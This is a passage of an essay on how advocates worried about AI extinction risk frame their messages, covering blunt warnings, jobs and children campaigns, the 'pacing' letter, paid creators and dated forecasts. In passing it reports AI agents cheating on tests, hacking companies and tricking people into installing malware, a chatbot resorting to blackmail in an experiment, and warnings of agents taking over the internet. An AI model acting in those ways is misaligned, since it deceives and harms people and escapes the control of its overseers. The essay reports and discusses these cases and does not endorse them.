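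Naming those responsible gives angry people a target. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named nobody, while Coxon named two companies. Campaigners cannot easily avoid naming names, because voters need to know whom a law would restrain, and the strongest messages in *UK Compass* identified who was responsible. Criticising a company's decisions is also very different from publishing an executive's address, as the document attributed to Moreno-Gama reportedly did.

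Extinction warnings may be most likely to encourage violence among people who believe that the disaster is preventable but that voting, protest and legislation are useless, because violence can then seem like the only option left. Believing that the disaster is inevitable does not lead to the same conclusion, since violence would be useless too. People who promote AI can also make lawful action seem pointless. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can create "a sense of desperation".

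The Altman case does not fit this explanation neatly. Moreno-Gama had spent time in the forum of a group that campaigns for a pause by lawful means, and his lawyer says he had argued for peaceful measures. If prosecutors are right about what he did next, he acted despite knowing of a lawful remedy, though he may have stopped believing it would work.

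## How should advocates speak if they believe the danger is real?

Advocates who think AI could end humanity disagree about whether to say so first, later or hardly at all. Some state the risk of extinction as plainly as they can. Others campaign on jobs and children, or begin with present harms, then describe a real incident, a future catastrophe and specific rules. A few prefer to describe a desirable future. All of them have to ask whether they are winning support for measures that would reduce existential risk, such as limits on training the most powerful models, or only for unrelated measures. They also have to ask whether it is honest to lead with a concern that is not their main one.

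### Saying it plainly

Nate Soares makes the best-known case for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), written while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was on pre-order. He argues that listeners treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the danger as obvious.

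He describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The friend, who helped write the bill, concluded from the veto that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares noticed that Ted Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as helping China or established companies, which suggested to him that politicians had never understood that such bills were about extinction. He thinks a bill that asks for little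 more than annual reports looks "fishy" when its supporters believe everyone might die. He concedes that he and his friend each read the veto as confirming what they already thought.

His newer evidence was the advance praise for the book. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a high rate, but few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. Members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it publicly. The praise shows that some influential people will hear the argument, but it does not show that they would vote for a ban.

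In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave three reasons for speaking bluntly: other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, audiences are numb to political manoeuvring, and only the "full unvarnished message" will motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. MIRI also makes a smaller request, for an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let governments halt dangerous AI work if they later decided to.

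Speaking plainly about the danger works well for directing support towards measures that address it. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone has a reason to want a ban or an off-switch, and little reason to be satisfied with age limits on chatbots. It is less clear how many people plain speech wins over. In Wilson's pilot study, about 80 per cent of participants said that a short text on catastrophic risk had made them more supportive of federal regulation, and 32 per cent said "much more". But the study had no control group, and participants could have taken "regulation" to mean almost anything.

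Blunt warnings are also honest only when the speaker believes them. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent would mislead an audience by talking as Soares does. He calls many of his colleagues cowardly, but some of them may be less certain than he is. Still, he is probably right that some experts hold back. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks for fear of seeming alarmist, and treats the failure to discuss AI's dangers openly as a danger too. The incentives have changed somewhat since 2020, now that an alarming post can attract 100 million views.

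### Campaigning on jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on the subjects that did best in their message test, to create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risk. Whether this works depends on what the campaign asks for. Independent tests before release could catch both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that breaks into computer systems. California's SB 243, by contrast, is a success for anyone worried about children's use of companion chatbots but does almost nothing about loss of control.

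Some measures can appeal both to people who fear an AI takeover and to people who don't. For example, researchers who want an international halt to superintelligence development point out that a halt would also prevent mass unemployment caused by AI and the misuse of very powerful systems.

One PauseAI organiser expected that people who joined for other reasons would eventually accept the extinction argument, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. The organiser persuaded the administrators of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to generative AI in art to share PauseAI's material, but it got no response. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. After about a year, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does. This is one person's experience, and it involved artists rather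 than parents or people afraid of losing office jobs. PauseAI was also asking for much more than most artists wanted.

### Starting from the present and ending with a rule

Engagious recommends a compromise in which the speaker moves from present harms to the Hugging Face attack, then to catastrophe and specific regulations. The firm had expected speakers to gain credibility on stranger problems by starting with familiar ones, but it had not foreseen how much a real incident would help.

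State legislators used part of this order in September 2026. The lead sponsors of three state laws opened *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) with reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these events "a warning shot to us all", then said that digital infrastructure and essential services would be at risk if researchers could not stop models from going rogue.

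Most of the six policies that Engagious tested are relevant to existential risk, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", though giving citizens more say over data centres is less so. None of the six would stop a company from building superintelligence, and participants supported them whether or not they feared catastrophe. The results therefore suggest that the longer script makes catastrophe seem more plausible, but not that it increases support for stronger measures.

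This approach is more honest because the speaker mentions every concern in one sitting. It works less well online, where many people will leave after the part about jobs.

### Describing a future worth wanting

Some advocates think the movement has neglected hope. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. These advocates argue that people will work harder for safety if they can picture what it would protect, such as better treatments for cancer or a tutor for every child. They also question whether fear of loss motivates people as strongly on AI as it does in psychologists' gambling experiments, where the stakes are small and people know the odds.

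Even MIRI says, in a footnote to its strategy, that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Advocates who agree can honestly describe this hopeful future, as long as they say that it depends on first learning how to build such systems safely.

The same description can also support the opposite policy, since a listener who believes AI will cure cancer may reasonably want it sooner. Roniger's experiment offers some evidence for this worry, because hopeful feelings reduced support for a pause, even though the hopeful article increased support for a regulator. People may also not believe the promises. Engagious' participants disliked its optimistic script and did not accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But that script argued against safety rules, and nobody appears to have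 tested a similar one that presents those rules as the way to get the benefits.

### Is it honest to lead with another concern?

People often stress different reasons to different audiences without lying. A doctor who worries mainly about cancer may tell a teenager that smoking causes bad breath. This is honest if the doctor believes the claim, would admit to worrying about cancer if asked, and gives advice that makes sense for the stated reason.

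A campaigner who sincerely worries about children and asks parents to support independent safety tests passes on all three counts. The parents get what they were promised, even if the campaigner also hopes the tests will prevent other harms. A campaigner who invokes children to win support for a bill that mainly restricts the training of large models does not pass. The parents could reasonably feel used, and opponents would have good reason to tell them what the bill mainly does.

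Phrases such as "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggest that campaigners have a hidden purpose, which is harder to do if their website already states it. One campaigner for candour argues that misleading statements also make other members of the movement less likely to be believed. MIRI claims that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version" in public. If so, a journalist who obtained one such private message could damage all of them.

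Some of this reticence may be legitimate, because an organisation can work on one part of a problem without stating its staff's views on the rest. But an advocate who believes AI might kill everyone is lying if they deny it when asked directly.

### "Pacing" as an alternative to doom and reassurance

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counts 1,224 signatories by the following day. A rough tally based on LinkedIn figures suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

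The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI blogger Zvi thinks the letter's success depended on this distinction, on saying "pacing" rather than "pause", and on not spelling out the existential threat. This let people with very different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race" if it is to survive. Another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to oppose a permanent pause.

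Soares thought the letter understated the danger. The signatories wrote that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed", and he compared them to engineers who say the same about a bridge that might collapse. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the recent hacking, while many signatories were thinking of machines that could replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defended it as the best available trade-off between how much a letter says and who will sign it.

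The press soon blurred the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. Nolan (2026) explained it accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but the headline described a "slowdown plan". Sam Altman adopted the new vocabulary at about the same time, saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

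Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the word a more specific meaning. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying alignment in the models of that period to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that current models can teach researchers so much that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger.

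In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. This is a useful reply to fatalism, but a probability estimate need not be fatalistic, since someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent may be averaging over wise and foolish choices. Most of the choices Amodei describes are for developers and governments to make, so an ordinary reader learns that the outcome can change but not how to affect it.

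"Pacing" therefore directs support towards measures that could reduce existential risk, and people who want AI's benefits can use the word sincerely. But people who support pacing may disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, while PauseAI exists to demand one. Critics also made the usual accusations despite his mild wording. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes reactions ranging from "this is a marketing ploy" to demands to stop the technology entirely. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

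### Adding a request to the warning

PauseAI and ControlAI both try to give frightened people something to do. PauseAI directs them to local chapters, protests and their representatives. It also connects current events to its main demand. When it protested against Google DeepMind for allegedly breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care. The organiser who had tried recruiting artists considered this a reasonable compromise, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise than to show that a forecast is correct.

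ControlAI asks politicians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI and encourages the public to contact them. One YouTube video it made with outside creators was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title is lurid, but it pairs a lethal threat with a very easy response.

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says that the default outcome "is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless" because nobody has built superintelligence yet. MIRI then calls for international coordination to stop the race to build it. This gives readers a remedy that might work, but their own part in it is mostly to donate.

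A request to act does not help people who doubt that petitions and protests achieve anything. One newcomer, who had followed the subject since the 2023 extinction statement, described feeling like a passenger while other people steered. When a volunteer recommended PauseAI and ControlAI, the newcomer replied that this missed the point, because years of failed protests had left people cynical. The newcomer suggested that campaigners publicise their victories at least as loudly as the danger. That suggestion fits the evidence on efficacy, provided the victories are real.

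### Paying influencers

Since at least 2025, AI safety groups have paid online creators to reach people who would not read an open letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

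The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would need almost 18 years to match what the two super PAC networks spent on Alex Bores's primary. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation could meet this requirement, so the creators did not have to talk about extinction.

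Creators can reach audiences that already trust them. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70 per cent women, talks about AI mainly in terms of work. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research organisation Palisade, instead tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and finds that they usually want to hear more.

Paying for attention also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but viewers might easily have thought that an AI system had killed someone.

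Green leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wants to expose viewers to several points of view, which is a defensible reason to accept a sponsored episode as long as the audience knows who paid for it. The published figures for these campaigns are mostly view counts. To find out whether the campaigns lead people to act, ControlAI could give each creator a separate link for contacting legislators and publish how many people used it.

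### Putting a date on the danger

A date makes a warning more urgent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Anyone who believes AI is moving quickly has an obvious reason to tell such slow institutions how little time they have.

The dates given in several warnings from 2026 will soon arrive. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* covers Amodei's January essay, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* repeats the deadline from Jacob Coxon's thread.

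| Warning | When given | When the date passes |
|---|---|---|
| World-transforming AI could be two years away (Semafor) | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| A swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months (Amodei) | September 2026 | March to September 2027 |
| Congress has "maybe a year" to act (Geoffrey Hinton) | September 2026 | About September 2027 |
| AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Mint) | September 2026 | Around 2030 |

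Three of these are only claims that something "could" happen, so a quiet year would not strictly refute them. The more confident the speakers were, the more credibility they should lose. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's odds are right or that there is no danger at all. If the forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance of disaster by a certain date and nothing happens, the listener should lower the chance that the forecaster was right from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the forecaster had said 10 per cent, the listener should lower it only to about 47 per cent.

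Real audiences are likely to be less forgiving, because they tend to remember the date and forget the "could". In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Many people soon shortened this to "12 years to save the planet", which the panel had not said. Wilson found that friends and family who doubted AI risk often told him that people always predict catastrophe from new technology and "each time it doesn't happen". Every missed deadline gives them another example. Extinction forecasts are especially prone to this problem because the only ones people can look back on are those that failed.

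Alarm can also peak too early even when advocates give no date. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language that recalled religion or science fiction, and that opinion then swung towards AI's opportunities just as the real danger grew closer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He recommends discussing risks in a sober, factual way that can "survive changing tides", and admitting that the concerns may prove mistaken. He risked his own credibility by giving a timeframe of 6–12 months, though people could at least check the prediction afterwards.

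Advocates can create urgency more safely by tying the warning to an event or a real political deadline, such as the date of a vote. For example, they can demand rules before companies let AI systems train their successors without supervision. MIRI says that "the clock is ticking" without giving a year, which avoids a failed prediction, though a warning with no end date may also lose its effect. Advocates who do give a date should say in advance what they would conclude if it passed.

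### Different messages for different people

These strategies conflict less when advocates use them with different audiences. MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, who need to understand why a drastic law would be necessary. It leaves grassroots organising to others. A parents' group can support safety testing without hearing an explanation of superintelligence. An interview with a hopeful computer scientist might best open with the medicine that safer AI could make possible.

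Radical campaigners may help moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people supported a movement's moderate faction more when the movement also had a radical one. But the effect came from radical tactics rather than a radical agenda, so it may not apply to an organisation like MIRI, which makes extreme demands by conventional means.

A broad coalition is possible when people can agree on a request. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders all endorsed a declaration of AI priorities that included "Keeping Humans In Charge". Many of the signatories do not share the movement's most extreme fears. But the declaration's wording is broad, and lawmakers drafting a bill would have to decide whether keeping humans in charge requires outside evaluators, a speed limit or a ban on superintelligence.

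Advocates also can't keep a message meant for one audience from reaching another. A worker who sees an advertisement about jobs can find the same group's warnings about extinction in a minute, and a senator's staff can read what a lobbyist posts for supporters. This causes little trouble if the messages differ only in emphasis. The problem is more serious when the requests conflict, for example if one visitor tells the senator that pausing AI would be a mistake and the next says that anything less than a pause will get everyone killed.
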